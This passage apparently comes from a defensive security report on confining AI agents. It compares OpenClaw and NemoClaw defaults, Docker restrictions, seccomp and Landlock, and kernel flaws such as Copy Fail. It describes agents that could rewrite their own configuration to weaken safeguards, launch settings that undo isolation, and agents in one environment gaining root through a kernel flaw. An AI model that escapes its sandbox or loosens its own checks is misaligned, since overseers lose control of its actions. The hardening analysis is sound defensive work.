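The project has closed most of these routes. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, as it stood in October 2026, the gateway will not start on any address beyond loopback unless the owner has configured a login. It rejects blank passwords and placeholders copied from published examples. It also rejects logins that arrive through a proxy on the same machine unless the owner has registered the proxy. One of the two settings in E2B's script no longer has any effect. The gateway still does not refuse a single-letter password, although the project's audit command warns about anything shorter than 24 characters.

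One default has become looser. If no address is set, a gateway that detects it is in a container now listens on all of the container's network interfaces, because a program listening only on the container's loopback can't be reached from outside. The compulsory login makes this tolerable, but a baseline for OpenClaw in containers should still set the address explicitly.

The default for command execution has not changed. In July, OpenClaw still described unrestricted execution as "the chosen default for trusted personal-assistant setups". By October, OpenClaw's *Security* was telling users that they were "in good shape" on the defaults. That is reasonable as a description of who can connect, but too generous for an agent that reads email from strangers and can run any command on its owner's machine.

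### What NVIDIA removed, kept and capped

NVIDIA makes the opposite assumption, that the agent's workload is untrusted. Its *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* describes deny-by-default controls on the network, file system, processes and model access. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for running agents in sandboxes, enforces most of these controls from outside the agent.

| | OpenClaw's own defaults | NemoClaw |
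| --- | --- | --- |
| Where commands run | On the user's machine | In a container |
| Outbound connections | Whatever the machine allows | Only listed destinations |
| System files | Whatever the user's account can change | Read-only |
| Compilers and netcat | Whatever the user has installed | Removed |
| The agent's settings folder | Writable | Writable |

The removed tools are gcc and g++ (compilers for C and C++), make (which organises builds) and netcat (which opens raw network connections). NVIDIA's *Review Sandbox Hardening* says they were removed because the agent does not need them at runtime. A team that needs a compiler can use one in a separate build stage and copy only the finished program into the image. However, some Python and Node.js packages compile C code during installation and will fail without a compiler. An agent whose job is to write C needs a custom image.

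NVIDIA kept three small utilities for inspecting and tidying files inside the sandbox: vi (a text editor), jq (which reads structured data files) and dos2unix (which repairs line endings). It asks users to make lasting changes in the source and rebuild the image. The April 2026 version of NVIDIA's *Sandbox Image Hardening* lists the same removals but does not include the passage about utilities. Keeping them adds little risk, since an agent with a command line can already read and edit any file that these programs can.

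The compressed image is still about 2.4 GB, according to NVIDIA. The company removed a few named tools and left the rest, which is closer to part (b) of CM-7, the list of forbidden items, than to part (a).

Two limits guard against the sandbox exhausting the host's resources. The sandbox user can run at most 512 processes, which stops a fork bomb, a program that keeps launching copies of itself until the machine stops responding. The limit on open files is 65,536. Docker would normally allow about a million, enough for one runaway process to use up the host's supply. An agent that retries a failing command in a loop could cause either problem without any attacker. NVIDIA documents that the limits don't cover a shell opened with OpenShell's connect command, because it starts outside the group of processes they apply to. NVIDIA's remedy is to set both limits in the container's launch settings.

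NemoClaw uses Landlock to keep system paths read-only, which protects files that other safeguards depend on. If an agent could replace a system program, it could leave a fake version for the next user or administrator to run. It could also change how the machine looks up internet addresses or which certificates it trusts, so that an impostor's server would pass for a real one.

### The writable settings folder

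The agent can now write to its home directory, including the OpenClaw folder that holds the configuration, saved state, workspace and plugins. In June, NVIDIA (2026) described a stricter layout with a read-only home, an unchangeable settings folder and a separate folder for data. NVIDIA says in its current documentation that the layout is intentionally writable so that agents can create files and use the standard home paths.

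This makes good practical sense because many programs save preferences or caches in the home directory and misbehave if they cannot. OpenClaw stores new plugins and session transcripts in its own folder, and it needs the transcripts to continue a conversation.

The drawback is that an agent can change the rules it runs under. OpenClaw's developers tell owners to treat anyone who can modify this folder as a trusted operator. By that standard, NemoClaw makes the agent a trusted operator of its own gateway, even though NemoClaw exists because the agent may be misled.

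OpenClaw has already had one flaw of this type. Its gateway has a tool that lets the model change settings, and a manually updated list blocked changes to the dangerous ones. The list fell behind as the software gained new settings. According to OSV's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, a misled model could then make lasting changes to command execution, network behaviour and credential forwarding. The developers replaced the list with a short allowlist, so new settings are now protected by default. But the allowlist governs only that tool, and file permissions control what other programs can write in the folder.

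If an agent rewrites its own settings, NemoClaw contains the damage better than plain OpenClaw would. OpenShell keeps the network rules and the Landlock policy outside the settings folder, so the agent does not gain access to new websites or system directories. It can still loosen OpenClaw's own checks within those limits, and the change persists into the next session.

NVIDIA already takes a middle course with NemoClaw's own folder. Root owns the parent directory and the deployment templates, and the agent can write only to certain subfolders and one configuration file. A baseline for OpenClaw could likewise give root ownership of the settings file and let the agent write to subfolders for transcripts and work. The agent's owner could then no longer change settings by asking the agent.

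NemoClaw's setup can also relax an OpenClaw safeguard by skipping the device check for connections from the same machine, according to an August preview of NVIDIA's *Understand Gateway and Secret Controls*. The audit report still lists the skipped check as an accepted finding and records whether NemoClaw or the user chose to skip it. If it is unknown who made the choice, the warning stays active. CM-6 calls for similar documentation of deviations.

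### Failing closed and failing open

A control fails closed if its failure stops the system, and fails open if the system carries on without it. NemoClaw does both.

Image selection fails closed. The installer picks an image by its digest, a checksum of its contents, and checks that it belongs to a complete and consistent set of published images. If the check fails or the installer cannot reach the registry, it stops before creating a sandbox and does not build a substitute. Users can still supply a custom image, but they then have to review it without NVIDIA's help. The switch from root to an ordinary account also fails closed. If the container starts as root and the program that makes the switch is missing, the agent does not start.

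Landlock fails open in NemoClaw. It needs Linux 5.13 or later with the feature enabled, and NemoClaw's policy sets it to "best effort", so on an older kernel the restriction is silently skipped. Ordinary file permissions still prevent an unprivileged account from overwriting most system files, but the owner loses the protection Landlock would add if somebody had set a permission wrongly.

The difference makes some sense commercially. A user blocked by a registry outage can try again in an hour, but one whose kernel lacks Landlock would be locked out of the product until they upgraded or changed machines. The policy matches Salaün's advice for applications that have to run anywhere, but a company that runs agents on its own servers knows which kernels it has. Its launch script can check for the directory that the kernel creates when Landlock is present, and refuse to start the agent if the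 directory is missing. NVIDIA publishes that check and a test that Landlock is blocking writes, but leaves it to the user to run them.

Failing to report that Landlock was skipped is harder to defend than skipping it, because a scanner that reads only the policy file would pass an installation where Landlock is not running.

### How much removing software achieves

The main evidence on trimming images predates the current agents. In *Machine Learning Systems Are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) examined 15 containers for training, tuning and serving machine-learning models, built on images from 2020 to 2022. They ran each container's task, logged the system calls to see which files it opened, and deleted every other file. They then scanned the original and trimmed containers for known vulnerabilities.

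Between 36% and 80% of each container's size was unused, and 13 of the 15 containers were more than half unused. Trimming shrank one container from 8.52 GB to 1.74 GB. The three containers that the researchers reran in full were as accurate and as fast as before. Trimming also removed between 66% and 99% of the known vulnerabilities.

Those percentages look weaker when the flaws are separated by severity. The table sums the study's counts across all 15 containers. Several containers share an image, so the sums count some flaws more than once, but the pattern also holds in most individual containers.

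| Severity | Before trimming | After trimming | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 250 | 197 | 21% |
| High | 2,219 | 1,270 | 43% |
| Medium | 11,953 | 2,343 | 80% |
| Low or negligible | 5,555 | 903 | 84% |
| All | 19,977 | 4,713 | 76% |

Most of the critical flaws were in files that the task used, and trimming cannot remove those.

The number of known flaws is also a poor measure of risk. In one of the containers with a 99% reduction, a single package of under 5 MB, linux-libc-dev, accounted for 462 of the 887 known flaws. That package contains header files, text that a compiler reads when it builds programs. Scanners attribute the Linux kernel's flaws to it because it comes from the kernel's source code. A container uses the host's kernel, so deleting the headers does not improve security, though it does remove 462 entries from the list an administrator has to review. The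 count can also understate risk. Zhang and colleagues found few reported flaws in the machine-learning packages, which made up most of the containers' size, but they suggest that researchers may not have examined those packages as closely.

A second difficulty is deciding what is unused. In *The Cure is in the Cause*, Zhang, Leitner and colleagues (2023) applied two trimming tools to the 20 most-downloaded application containers on Docker Hub, a public registry. They wrote two to seven test workloads for each container, ran them while the tools monitored, and reran them on the trimmed version. One tool produced a working container in 7 cases and the other in 8. The remaining containers failed the same tests that the tools had monitored. The tools missed some kinds of file access, such as changing a file's owner, and began monitoring only after the container had started, so they deleted files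 it needed during start-up.

The team then built a tool that works inside the container's file system and records each file as it is read. It successfully trimmed all 20 containers, more than half of which turned out to be over 60% unused. This solves the recording problem, but the tool still removes any file that the tests didn't need. The 2022 study defends the method on the ground that a machine-learning container normally does one job, but an agent's container does more than one. A program that an agent needs only once a month, for example to open an unusual file format, would be among the first removed.

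Neither study measured an agent's image, so the 66% to 99% range does not measure the benefit of NemoClaw's approach. NVIDIA's method is more cautious because a person chose four tools to remove that the agent clearly does not need, so it will remove fewer flaws but also break fewer tasks.

Removing software from an image is less effective against agents because they can reinstall it. NemoClaw blocks all outbound connections except to listed destinations, and NVIDIA warns that data could leave through any destination an owner adds. Software could also come in that way. If the owner allows a package repository so that the agent can install Python libraries, the agent can often download a compiler from it too. The system directories are read-only, but the agent can install the compiler in its writable home directory. Removing gcc therefore does little without a strict list of destinations,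 and an owner who needs the repository should assume the agent can get a compiler.

### Whether defaults matter more than options

OpenClaw offered a sandbox, a strict configuration and an audit command in the first half of 2026. The argument that defaults matter more than options depends on people leaving such features switched off. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), a paper about a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs, includes a survey of 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents. Of those 68, 26 (38.2%) were using an isolated environment, 7 had stopped using one and 35 had never tried one.

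The 35 who had never tried could give several reasons. The most common, given by 21, was that they had never considered it. Eleven did not know of a good option, 9 thought the benefit was not worth the effort, and only 4 had looked into a sandbox and found it too difficult. This is fairly direct support for safe defaults, because an optional safeguard does not help people who have never thought about using it.

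The survey was small and informal. Prasakis recruited through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and Georgia Tech. A third of the agent users worked in cybersecurity, so Prasakis expects real adoption to be well below 38.2%. The figure may also understate adoption, because the survey counts 7 of the 35 as never having used a sandbox even though they relied on the one built into their coding agent, which may have been protecting them.

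OpenClaw's network setting complicates the argument. By default, the software was safely bound to the loopback address, yet tens of thousands of installations ended up exposed to the internet. Users had little reason to change the unrestricted command line because it caused them no trouble in daily use, but the loopback address blocked the feature they had installed the software for. People seem to keep a safe default when they don't notice it, and to take the quickest way around it when it blocks something they want.

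Of the 33 respondents who had used a sandbox, 8 had trouble with networking, 8 disliked setting up their tools and logins again, and 7 found it hard to share files with the host. Prasakis designed SideKernel around those complaints. It automatically shares the current folder with the agent and makes any network port the agent opens available on the Mac. Prasakis notes that these features let the agent destroy anything in the shared folder and let a malicious agent expose a harmful service to the host.

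## A restricted container, setting by setting

A company that runs agents on its own Linux servers can give up some convenience for tighter limits. Anthropic's deployment guide gives a single Docker command that starts a container with about a dozen restrictions. Docker will also start the same image without them, so a baseline has to list each restriction, and its maintainer has to know what each may break.

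| Setting in the command | What it takes away | What may stop working |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `--user 1000:1000` | The root account | Writing to folders that root owns |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | Gaining rights by starting a special program | `sudo` and `su` |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | Every Linux capability | Installing system packages, changing file owners |
| `--security-opt seccomp=` (a file) | System calls outside the profile | Any program that needs an unlisted call |
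| `--read-only` | Changes to the image's files | Programs that write logs or caches to system folders |
| `--tmpfs` for `/tmp` and the home folder | Files that outlast the container, and running programs from these folders | Large downloads, some Python packages |
| Code folder mounted `:ro` | Changes to the source code | Any task that edits code |
| `--memory 2g`, `--cpus 2` | The rest of the host's memory and processor time | Large builds and test suites |
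| `--pids-limit 100` | More than 100 processes or threads | Browsers, parallel builds |
| `--network none` | All direct connections | Everything online, unless a proxy carries it |

### The agent's account

A container's root account normally has the same user ID as the host's, so code that escaped as root would control the host. Anthropic's command therefore runs the agent as an ordinary account with user ID 1000. The guide also mentions `--userns-remap`, which maps the container's root to an unprivileged account on the host, but an administrator has to configure it for the whole Docker installation. Many Linux distributions give ID 1000 to the first regular user, so on a developer's laptop the agent would have that user's rights over any folder mounted into the container. An ID that no host account uses is safer.

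An ordinary user can still gain rights by starting certain programs. Linux lets an administrator mark a program file so that it runs with the file owner's rights, which is how `sudo` works, or with particular capabilities. The Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* describes a flag that makes the kernel ignore both kinds of marking. Every process the agent starts inherits the flag, and no process can clear it. The flag only applies when a program starts, so a process that already holds the necessary capability can still switch to another user.

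Dropping all capabilities deals with that case. The option removes the 14 capabilities that Docker normally leaves to a container's root account, such as changing a file's owner or ignoring file permissions. Anthropic's examples of what it removes are the powers to administer the network and the system, but Docker withholds both by default. Dropping all capabilities would not be enough alone, because a root account without them still owns the system files.

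With these three settings in place, an agent cannot install system packages, so its team has to build them into the image.

### Files and credentials

The read-only setting stops an agent from altering the programs in its container, whether by mistake or because of an injected instruction. Most programs need somewhere to write, so the command adds two folders that exist only in memory, 100 MB for temporary files and 500 MB for the home directory. They disappear when the container stops. Until then, their contents count towards the container's 2 GB of memory, so an agent that downloads a large dataset may run out of both storage space and memory.

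The command also prevents programs from being run directly from these folders. This stops a downloaded program file from running but not a Python script, because the interpreter is in the image and only needs to read the script. It also breaks Python packages with compiled parts if the agent installs them in its home directory, so a coding agent may need one folder without this restriction.

The example in Anthropic's guide mounts the source code read-only, which suits an agent that reviews code. For agents that edit code, the guide suggests an overlay file system, which stores changes in a separate layer so a person can inspect them before applying or discarding them.

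Read-only access still lets an agent leak whatever it can read. Anthropic lists files to leave out, including `.env` files (which often contain passwords), cloud access keys, package registry tokens and private keys. It suggests filtering out such files or copying only the source files the agent needs. Copying is safer because a filter misses any secret with an unexpected file name. The copy should also leave out the project's Git history if the task allows, because old versions may contain deleted passwords.

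### Memory, processes and the network

The memory, processor and process limits protect the host and everything else on it from an agent that starts a runaway job. When a container exceeds its memory limit, the kernel kills a process in it. The processor limit only slows the container down. Anthropic's limit of 100 processes is much stricter than NVIDIA's 512. Linux counts each thread towards the limit, so a single browser can reach 100.

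Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose these numbers, and they are best treated as placeholders. Docker's *What is Sandbox Security?* (2026) advises measuring what the workload uses, setting the limit at the observed peak plus a margin, and expecting to adjust it. The peak is harder to find for an agent than for a web server, because one task may edit a text file and the next may compile a large program.

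The last restriction removes the container's direct network access. The container can reach the outside only through a proxy on the host, which it connects to over a Unix socket, a special file that programs on the same machine use to exchange data.

### How a seccomp filter is built

The seccomp setting points to a text file called a profile. The profile sets a default action for system calls, then lists the calls to allow. Docker's own profile refuses calls by default with a "permission denied" error. A rule can also depend on a call's argument if the argument is a plain number. For example, Docker allows programs to create network sockets but refuses two types of socket. Docker's software translates the profile into a small program that the kernel runs on every system call.

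That program has to check the processor architecture as well as the call's number, because the same number can mean different calls on different architectures. Linux kernel documentation describes omitting this check as the biggest pitfall. If a process has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest result, so code inside the container can add restrictions but never remove any.

Wan, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Sandboxes for Linux Containers*, traced Docker's hello-world container, which prints a message and exits, and counted 24 system calls. Printing and exiting took two, and Docker's start-up process made the other 22. The filter had to allow those 22 as well, because the start-up process had to install it before giving up its own privileges. With the no-new-privileges flag, installing a filter no longer requires those privileges, so the container software can install it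 later and allow fewer calls.

Docker's default profile is a compromise meant to suit most applications, so it mainly blocks calls they rarely make, such as those that set the clock or load code into the kernel. More than half of the blocked calls in Docker's published table also require a capability, so they would fail anyway in a container that has none. The default profile therefore adds less to Anthropic's command than the figure of 44 calls suggests. Its most useful blocks there are on calls that need no capability, such as those of io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data. Docker blocks io_uring because attackers can use flaws in it to break out of containers.

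Docker's manual recommends keeping the default profile, but its June 2026 article recommends custom profiles for high-security workloads. One good reason to keep the default is that a custom profile replaces it and does not receive later changes to it. Docker recently blocked one type of socket because of a kernel flaw, CVE-2026-31431, and a team with its own profile would have had to add that block itself. It makes sense to build a custom profile by removing calls from the allowed list in Docker's current profile, and to compare the two after each Docker release.

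### Two ways to derive a narrower filter

One method is to record the system calls a container makes during a test run and allow only those. Wan and colleagues did this for eight popular containers and got lists of 66 to 105 calls, compared with the roughly 300 that Docker allowed. The lists stopped growing within two minutes. The containers' core functions still worked under the new filters, which slowed the containers by about 2% at most.

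The alternative is to analyse the program without running it. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (Zhan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that traces every path from a program through its libraries to the kernel. Across 100 programs written in C or C++, the tool allowed an average of 87 of 335 system calls, but the programs used an average of only 14 when run with various inputs. Much of the difference arises because programs often decide at run time which function to use, so the analysis has to allow for every function that might fit.

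The short lists from recording were not fully reliable either. In later tests, the database MySQL made as many as seven calls that the recording had missed, and a filter based on the recording would have blocked them. Zhan and colleagues instead allow the longer list but check each rare call, as it happens, against the paths that the analysis found. This reduced speed by about 1%.

Neither method works well for an agent that writes code, because both describe software that already exists. A recording misses any new calls that the agent's next script needs, and an analysis cannot examine a script that the agent hasn't written yet. The analysis could cover the Python interpreter instead, but a Python script can make almost any system call, so the list would be very long.

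Research on Node.js, a system for running JavaScript on servers, shows a milder form of the problem. JavaScript programs can assemble new code as text and run it, and static analysis misses that code. *HODOR* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) filled some of the gaps by also running the programs. Across 168 applications that attackers could trick into running arbitrary code or commands, its filters left an average of 19% of system calls available. This works because those applications have no legitimate reason to run a stranger's code. A coding agent routinely runs new code, and a script makes the same system calls whether the agent or an attacker wrote it.

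Writing the list by hand is no more dependable. Alhindi and Hallett (2025), in *Playing in the Sandbox*, gave seven developers with seccomp experience an hour to restrict the same 115-line program. Six produced working filters, which named between 9 and 27 calls. Two developers forgot the call that the program needs to exit after an error, a mistake that would show up only after something else had gone wrong. The researchers acknowledge that seven people is a tiny sample, but the program was also far simpler than an agent.

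*ClawLess* (2026) instead requires people to decide what the agent may read, write and contact, but not to predict what code it will run. Software translates those permissions into checks on system calls, and scripts that the agent runs get a subset of its permissions.

This suggests that a baseline should treat fixed tools and general ones differently. A program that only converts documents can have its own container and a narrow system-call filter, derived by analysing the program and checked against recordings of the calls it makes. A container that gives the agent a command line should use Docker's current profile, minus any calls that the agent's tasks clearly rule out.

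### Settings that undo the rest

Some launch settings cancel most of the restrictions above, and people usually add them for ordinary reasons.

| Setting | What it undoes | Why people add it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `--privileged` | Restores every capability, opens the host's devices and turns off Docker's default filter | A program failed with "permission denied" |
| Mounting `docker.sock` | Lets code in the container control Docker on the host | The agent has to build or start containers |
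| `seccomp=unconfined` | Removes the system call filter | A debugger or unusual program failed |
| `--pid=host` | Shows the container every process on the machine | Monitoring or debugging |
| `--network host` | Gives the container the host's network, bypassing the proxy | A port was hard to reach |
| Mounting the host's root or home folder | Exposes the host's files and keys | Sharing files was inconvenient |

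The file `docker.sock` is the control socket for Docker's engine, which usually runs as root and starts containers with whatever settings it receives. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that allowing access to it effectively grants access to the host. Mounting the socket read-only protects the file but doesn't stop programs from sending messages through it. For example, Anthropic's command mounts the proxy's socket read-only, and the container can still use the proxy.

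Most baselines allow exceptions if someone records a reason and accepts the risk. That works for a setting such as the process limit, because raising it from 100 to 300 leaves the other restrictions intact. Allowing privileged mode, however, would waive nearly everything else in the baseline. Docker gives a privileged container every capability even if the same command includes `--cap-drop ALL`, so a scanner that checks only for that option would wrongly pass the container.

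A baseline should therefore forbid these settings, and the program that launches the containers should refuse them. Existing standards forbid one of them, disabling the default seccomp profile. Tenable's *5.21 Ensure the default seccomp profile is not Disabled* reproduces an item from the CIS Benchmark for Docker, and ATO Pathways has a copy of the US military's equivalent rule, which rates a violation as high severity. Administrators can use `docker inspect` to see a running container's actual settings.

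An agent that must build containers should get its own container engine. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* mentions Docker Sandboxes, a product that puts a separate engine inside a microVM.

### Sandboxes for a single process

Developers who find containers cumbersome can restrict a single process and everything it starts. Anthropic's sandbox runtime does this with features built into the operating system: bubblewrap on Linux, which gives a process a restricted view of the machine, and Seatbelt on a Mac. The runtime needs no container image or engine. By default, it blocks the network and allows writes to only a few folders.

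Claude Code also has a built-in sandbox that uses the same technology but covers only shell commands. File tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) run outside it. Anthropic therefore advises running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the runtime when nobody is there to approve its actions.

A container can access only the host folders that someone has mounted. By contrast, Anthropic's built-in sandbox can read the whole computer by default, apart from certain denied directories, so the owner has to remember to deny access to every folder that contains secrets.

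The runtime automatically blocks some dangerous writes, such as changes to the scripts that run when a user opens a terminal. On Linux it lists the paths to block only once, at launch, so the list does not cover a repository that the agent creates later. Anthropic also warns that other writable folders may contain Claude Code's configuration. An agent that changes those files could add commands that run without a sandbox the next time someone starts Claude Code. OpenClaw's writable settings folder poses a similar problem. The remedy is to explicitly deny writes to the paths that hold Claude Code's configuration.

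Both sandboxes need checks at start-up. If the built-in sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless the owner sets `failIfUnavailable`. The runtime will not start if its settings file is invalid, which is safer. However, GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a flaw in an early version of the runtime. It did not properly enforce network limits if the list of allowed sites was empty, so users who wanted no network access had the least protection. Version 0.0.16 fixed the flaw. A baseline should require at least that version and include a test connection that must fail.

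*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes another process sandbox, designed for agents that run dozens of short commands a minute. The kernel enforces rules that can be decided before a command starts, using Landlock for folders and ports and a seccomp filter for system calls that are always forbidden. Other rules depend on details known only while the command runs, such as which address it tries to contact. For those, the kernel pauses the command and notifies a supervisor, a separate process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself, so the command cannot swap in a different address after the check.

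The supervisor also lets the harness tighten the rules during a run, for example by allowing network access while an agent installs packages and withdrawing it when the tests begin. This suits generated code better than a fixed list of calls because it doesn't depend on knowing what the code will do. Sandlock requires version 6 of Landlock's interface and won't run on older kernels, whereas NemoClaw still runs, but without the protection.

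Wang and Zheng measured the cost on a modest workstation, partly with Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory.

| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running a trivial command | About 1 ms | About 6 ms | About 260 ms |
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 57,000 |
| Typical round trip for a small network message | 0.020 ms | 0.055 ms | 0.019 ms |

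Start-up time matters if every command gets a new sandbox. Starting thirty sandboxes would take about 8 seconds in Docker and 0.2 seconds in Sandlock. A team that keeps one container for a whole session waits for Docker to start only once and would hardly notice the delay. The Redis test used only rules that the kernel enforces, so its excellent result doesn't include the supervisor's overhead. In the network test, the supervisor added about 0.035 ms per message, which is still tiny beside a model's response time of 100 ms or more.

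Sandlock is weaker than Docker at limiting resources. Its supervisor counts the memory and processes that a program requests, while Docker has the kernel enforce the limits. Wang and Zheng consider Sandlock's method adequate for buggy code but the kernel's method stronger against hostile code. They also tested ten cases of permitted and forbidden actions, and Sandlock handled all of them correctly. Ten cases are few for a security tool, though, and Wang works for the company that develops Sandlock.

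### The shared kernel

Even with every setting in Anthropic's command, the container shares the host's kernel, which enforces the user account, the read-only files and the memory limit. An attacker who takes control of the kernel through a flaw can ignore all these restrictions, and Docker's article warns that kernel vulnerabilities bypass every control of this type. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock does not defend against kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for hostile code on shared machines.

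According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, Anthropic isolates Claude.ai with gVisor, Claude Code with a process sandbox when it runs locally, and Claude Cowork with a full virtual machine.

A narrow filter reduces the risk from kernel flaws without removing it. Zhan and colleagues matched known flaws to the system calls that reach them. Their analysis-based filters blocked access to 87 flaws for at least some of the 100 programs, and to 50 flaws for all 100 programs. Docker's default profile allows more system calls, and it blocked the type of socket behind CVE-2026-31431 only after the flaw became known. Until then, containers on the default profile could reach the flawed code, although few programs use that type of socket.

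## Copy Fail: the case for switching off unused kernel features

On 29 April 2026, researchers published CVE-2026-31431, a Linux kernel flaw they named Copy Fail. It let an ordinary user become root on almost any Linux machine, and attack code was public before many distributions had a patch. The flaw is in AF_ALG, an interface that lets programs use the kernel to encrypt data. Few programs use it, because libraries such as OpenSSL can encrypt data without the kernel. Kernel developers introduced the flaw in a 2017 optimisation, and *Copy Fail Mitigation* reports that the fix reverts that optimisation.

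The security company Theori found the flaw in about an hour using a single prompt to an AI tool, according to Bugcrowd, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws. Bugcrowd listed sandboxes that run AI-generated code among the systems at highest risk. The attack requires only an ordinary account and the ability to run programs, both of which an agent with a command line already has.

Dropping a container's Linux capabilities did not stop the attack, because it needed none. Docker (2026) warned that the damage could spread beyond one container, since the flaw affects memory that the kernel shares between the host and all its containers. Linuxfabrik's *Kernel Vulnerability 'Copy Fail' (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026) also warns of escape to the host. Bugcrowd lists gVisor and the microVM software Firecracker as unaffected.

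### When each defence worked

| Defence | Works if | Fails if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking the module | The feature is a separate module, as on Debian and Ubuntu | The distribution compiles the feature into the kernel, as Red Hat does |
| Boot option | The feature is compiled in | Nobody has restarted the machine since adding the option |
| Seccomp rule against AF_ALG sockets | The program uses the modern system call for creating sockets | The program uses an older call, or runs outside the container |
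| AppArmor or SELinux rule | The host runs one of these systems with the rule loaded | The host runs neither, or the rule does not cover the process |
| Kernel patch | The machine has restarted with the patched kernel | The distribution has not released a patch |

Linux can keep parts of the kernel in separate files, called modules, and load each one when a program first needs it. On Debian and Ubuntu, the flawed code is in a module called `algif_aead`. An administrator can add one line to a settings file so that every attempt to load the module fails, then unload it if it is already loaded. No restart is necessary. Linuxfabrik recommends then trying to load the module to confirm that an error appears.

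On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and its relatives, the same line does nothing because the code is built into the kernel. A scanner that checked only for the line would pass an exposed machine. These systems need the boot option `initcall_blacklist=algif_aead_init`, which makes the kernel skip the function that starts the feature. Solar Designer (2026) confirmed in *CVE-2026-31431*, a message to the oss-security mailing list, that this worked on Rocky Linux 9.7. Linuxfabrik describes two variants, one that disables all of AF_ALG and one that disables only the affected algorithm. Disabling all of AF_ALG suits a permanent baseline, provided that nothing on the machine uses it, because the next flaw may be in a different part of the interface.

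Docker's default seccomp filter began blocking AF_ALG sockets in version 29.4.2, but Linux has an older system call, `socketcall`, that can also create them. It passes its arguments through a pointer, which a seccomp filter cannot follow. Docker therefore blocked `socketcall` completely, assuming that only very old software still used it. This broke networking for many 32-bit programs, including all those written in Go.

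Docker's second attempt used mandatory access control, in which the kernel enforces an administrator's rules on every program they cover, even one running as root. The two main systems are AppArmor, which Ubuntu and Debian use, and SELinux, which Red Hat uses. Both check the request when the kernel creates the socket, so the check applies whichever system call the program used. In version 29.4.3, Docker unblocked the older call and added a rule for each system. The AppArmor rule is part of Docker's default profile, but the SELinux rule works only if an administrator has loaded it and started Docker with SELinux support.

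Docker says that users of version 29.4.3 or later are not exposed, but later in the same post it acknowledges that the older call remains open on hosts with neither system. Docker's reference page for the default filter still lists the older call as blocked. A version number is therefore weak evidence of protection. A baseline should include a test that tries to create an AF_ALG socket from inside a container, using each call in turn, and passes only if both attempts fail. Docker's rules also don't protect a harness that runs directly on the host, which is one reason Linuxfabrik wants the block applied there.

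The patch is the only one of the five that repairs the flaw. Red Hat released its patches around 4 May. Ubuntu still had none on 27 May, according to Docker, so its users depended on the other defences for at least four weeks. Linuxfabrik notes that CISA had listed the flaw as actively exploited since 1 May. An unpatched kernel is also dangerous without an outside attacker. SecurityWeek reports that in July 2026, agents in an OpenAI environment used a different kernel flaw, already public, to gain root on their host.

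Linuxfabrik advises administrators to remove the block after patching. That is sensible on a machine where a program needs AF_ALG, but on other machines it reopens an unused interface with a poor security record.

### What held on OpenShift

Red Hat tested Copy Fail on OpenShift, its platform for running containers. The tester became root inside a container almost immediately but could not reach the host from there. In a second round of tests, Red Hat used Fragnesia, a related flaw published two weeks later, and weakened the container's settings in stages while leaving the kernel vulnerable.

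With OpenShift's default settings, the attack failed at the start because the container could not create a user namespace. A user namespace is a private environment in which an ordinary user has root's powers, but only within it. Those powers let the user reach kernel code normally reserved for root. The tester then let the container run as root, as is often done for old applications, and SELinux still blocked the namespace. Finally, the tester made the container privileged and turned off its seccomp filter. The container could then create a user namespace, but SELinux stopped it from gaining the powers the attack required.

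This is good evidence for having several independent layers, particularly since a baseline for agents should forbid the last configuration anyway. However, the vendor was testing its own product, and a third attack could succeed where these two failed. Unlike Fragnesia, Copy Fail needed no user namespace, so the default setting that stopped Fragnesia at once did not prevent the tester from becoming root inside the container.

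### The flaws that followed

Four more flaws that could let an ordinary user become root or access root's secrets became public in the next three weeks. *Paranoia is baseline now* (Héja, 2026) lists the kernel features involved.

| Published | Flaw | Feature involved | Setting that closes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 May | Dirty Frag | IPsec (encrypted network links) and rxrpc (a protocol for a network file system) | Block modules `esp4`, `esp6` and `rxrpc` |
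| 13 May | Fragnesia | IPsec | Block the same modules |
| 20 May | ssh-keysign-pwn | Process tracing, which debuggers use | Restrict or disable tracing |
| 21 May | PinTheft | RDS (a protocol for database clusters) and io_uring | Block module `rds`, or disable io_uring |

Héja considers four of the five flaws, counting Copy Fail, to be nearly the same bug in different places. Red Hat reached a similar conclusion and mentions another flaw, DirtyDecrypt, which also involves rxrpc.

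Blocking `algif_aead` on 29 April did not protect machines against Dirty Frag on 7 May. Administrators who disable a feature only after someone finds a flaw in it are still reacting to one flaw at a time, much like those who wait for patches. Blocking the modules behind Dirty Frag, however, also protected machines from Fragnesia six days later. Héja attributes Fragnesia to a faulty hotfix, so administrators who had relied on the hotfix alone were worse off than those who had blocked the modules. Stock Ubuntu already blocked a set of rarely used modules, so its users were safe from PinTheft before anyone knew about the flaw.

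Patches can also alert attackers. iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* describes how a researcher found a flaw of the same class as Dirty Frag by reading a public change to the kernel's code. The researcher did not know that others had agreed to keep Dirty Frag secret until patches were ready. The researcher used no AI, so AI tools do not explain the whole wave of discoveries.

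### How many unknown flaws the kernel contains

These cases suggest a general argument for switching off unused kernel features before anyone finds a flaw in them. It has three premises: that unused code can contain unknown flaws, that an attacker can reach this code unless someone disables it, and that disabling it takes little effort. *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code* (Rohlf, 2026) gives Anthropic's version of the argument. Rohlf argues that fixing one critical flaw reveals nothing about those that remain, whereas making code harder to reach reduces the severity of flaws that nobody has found.

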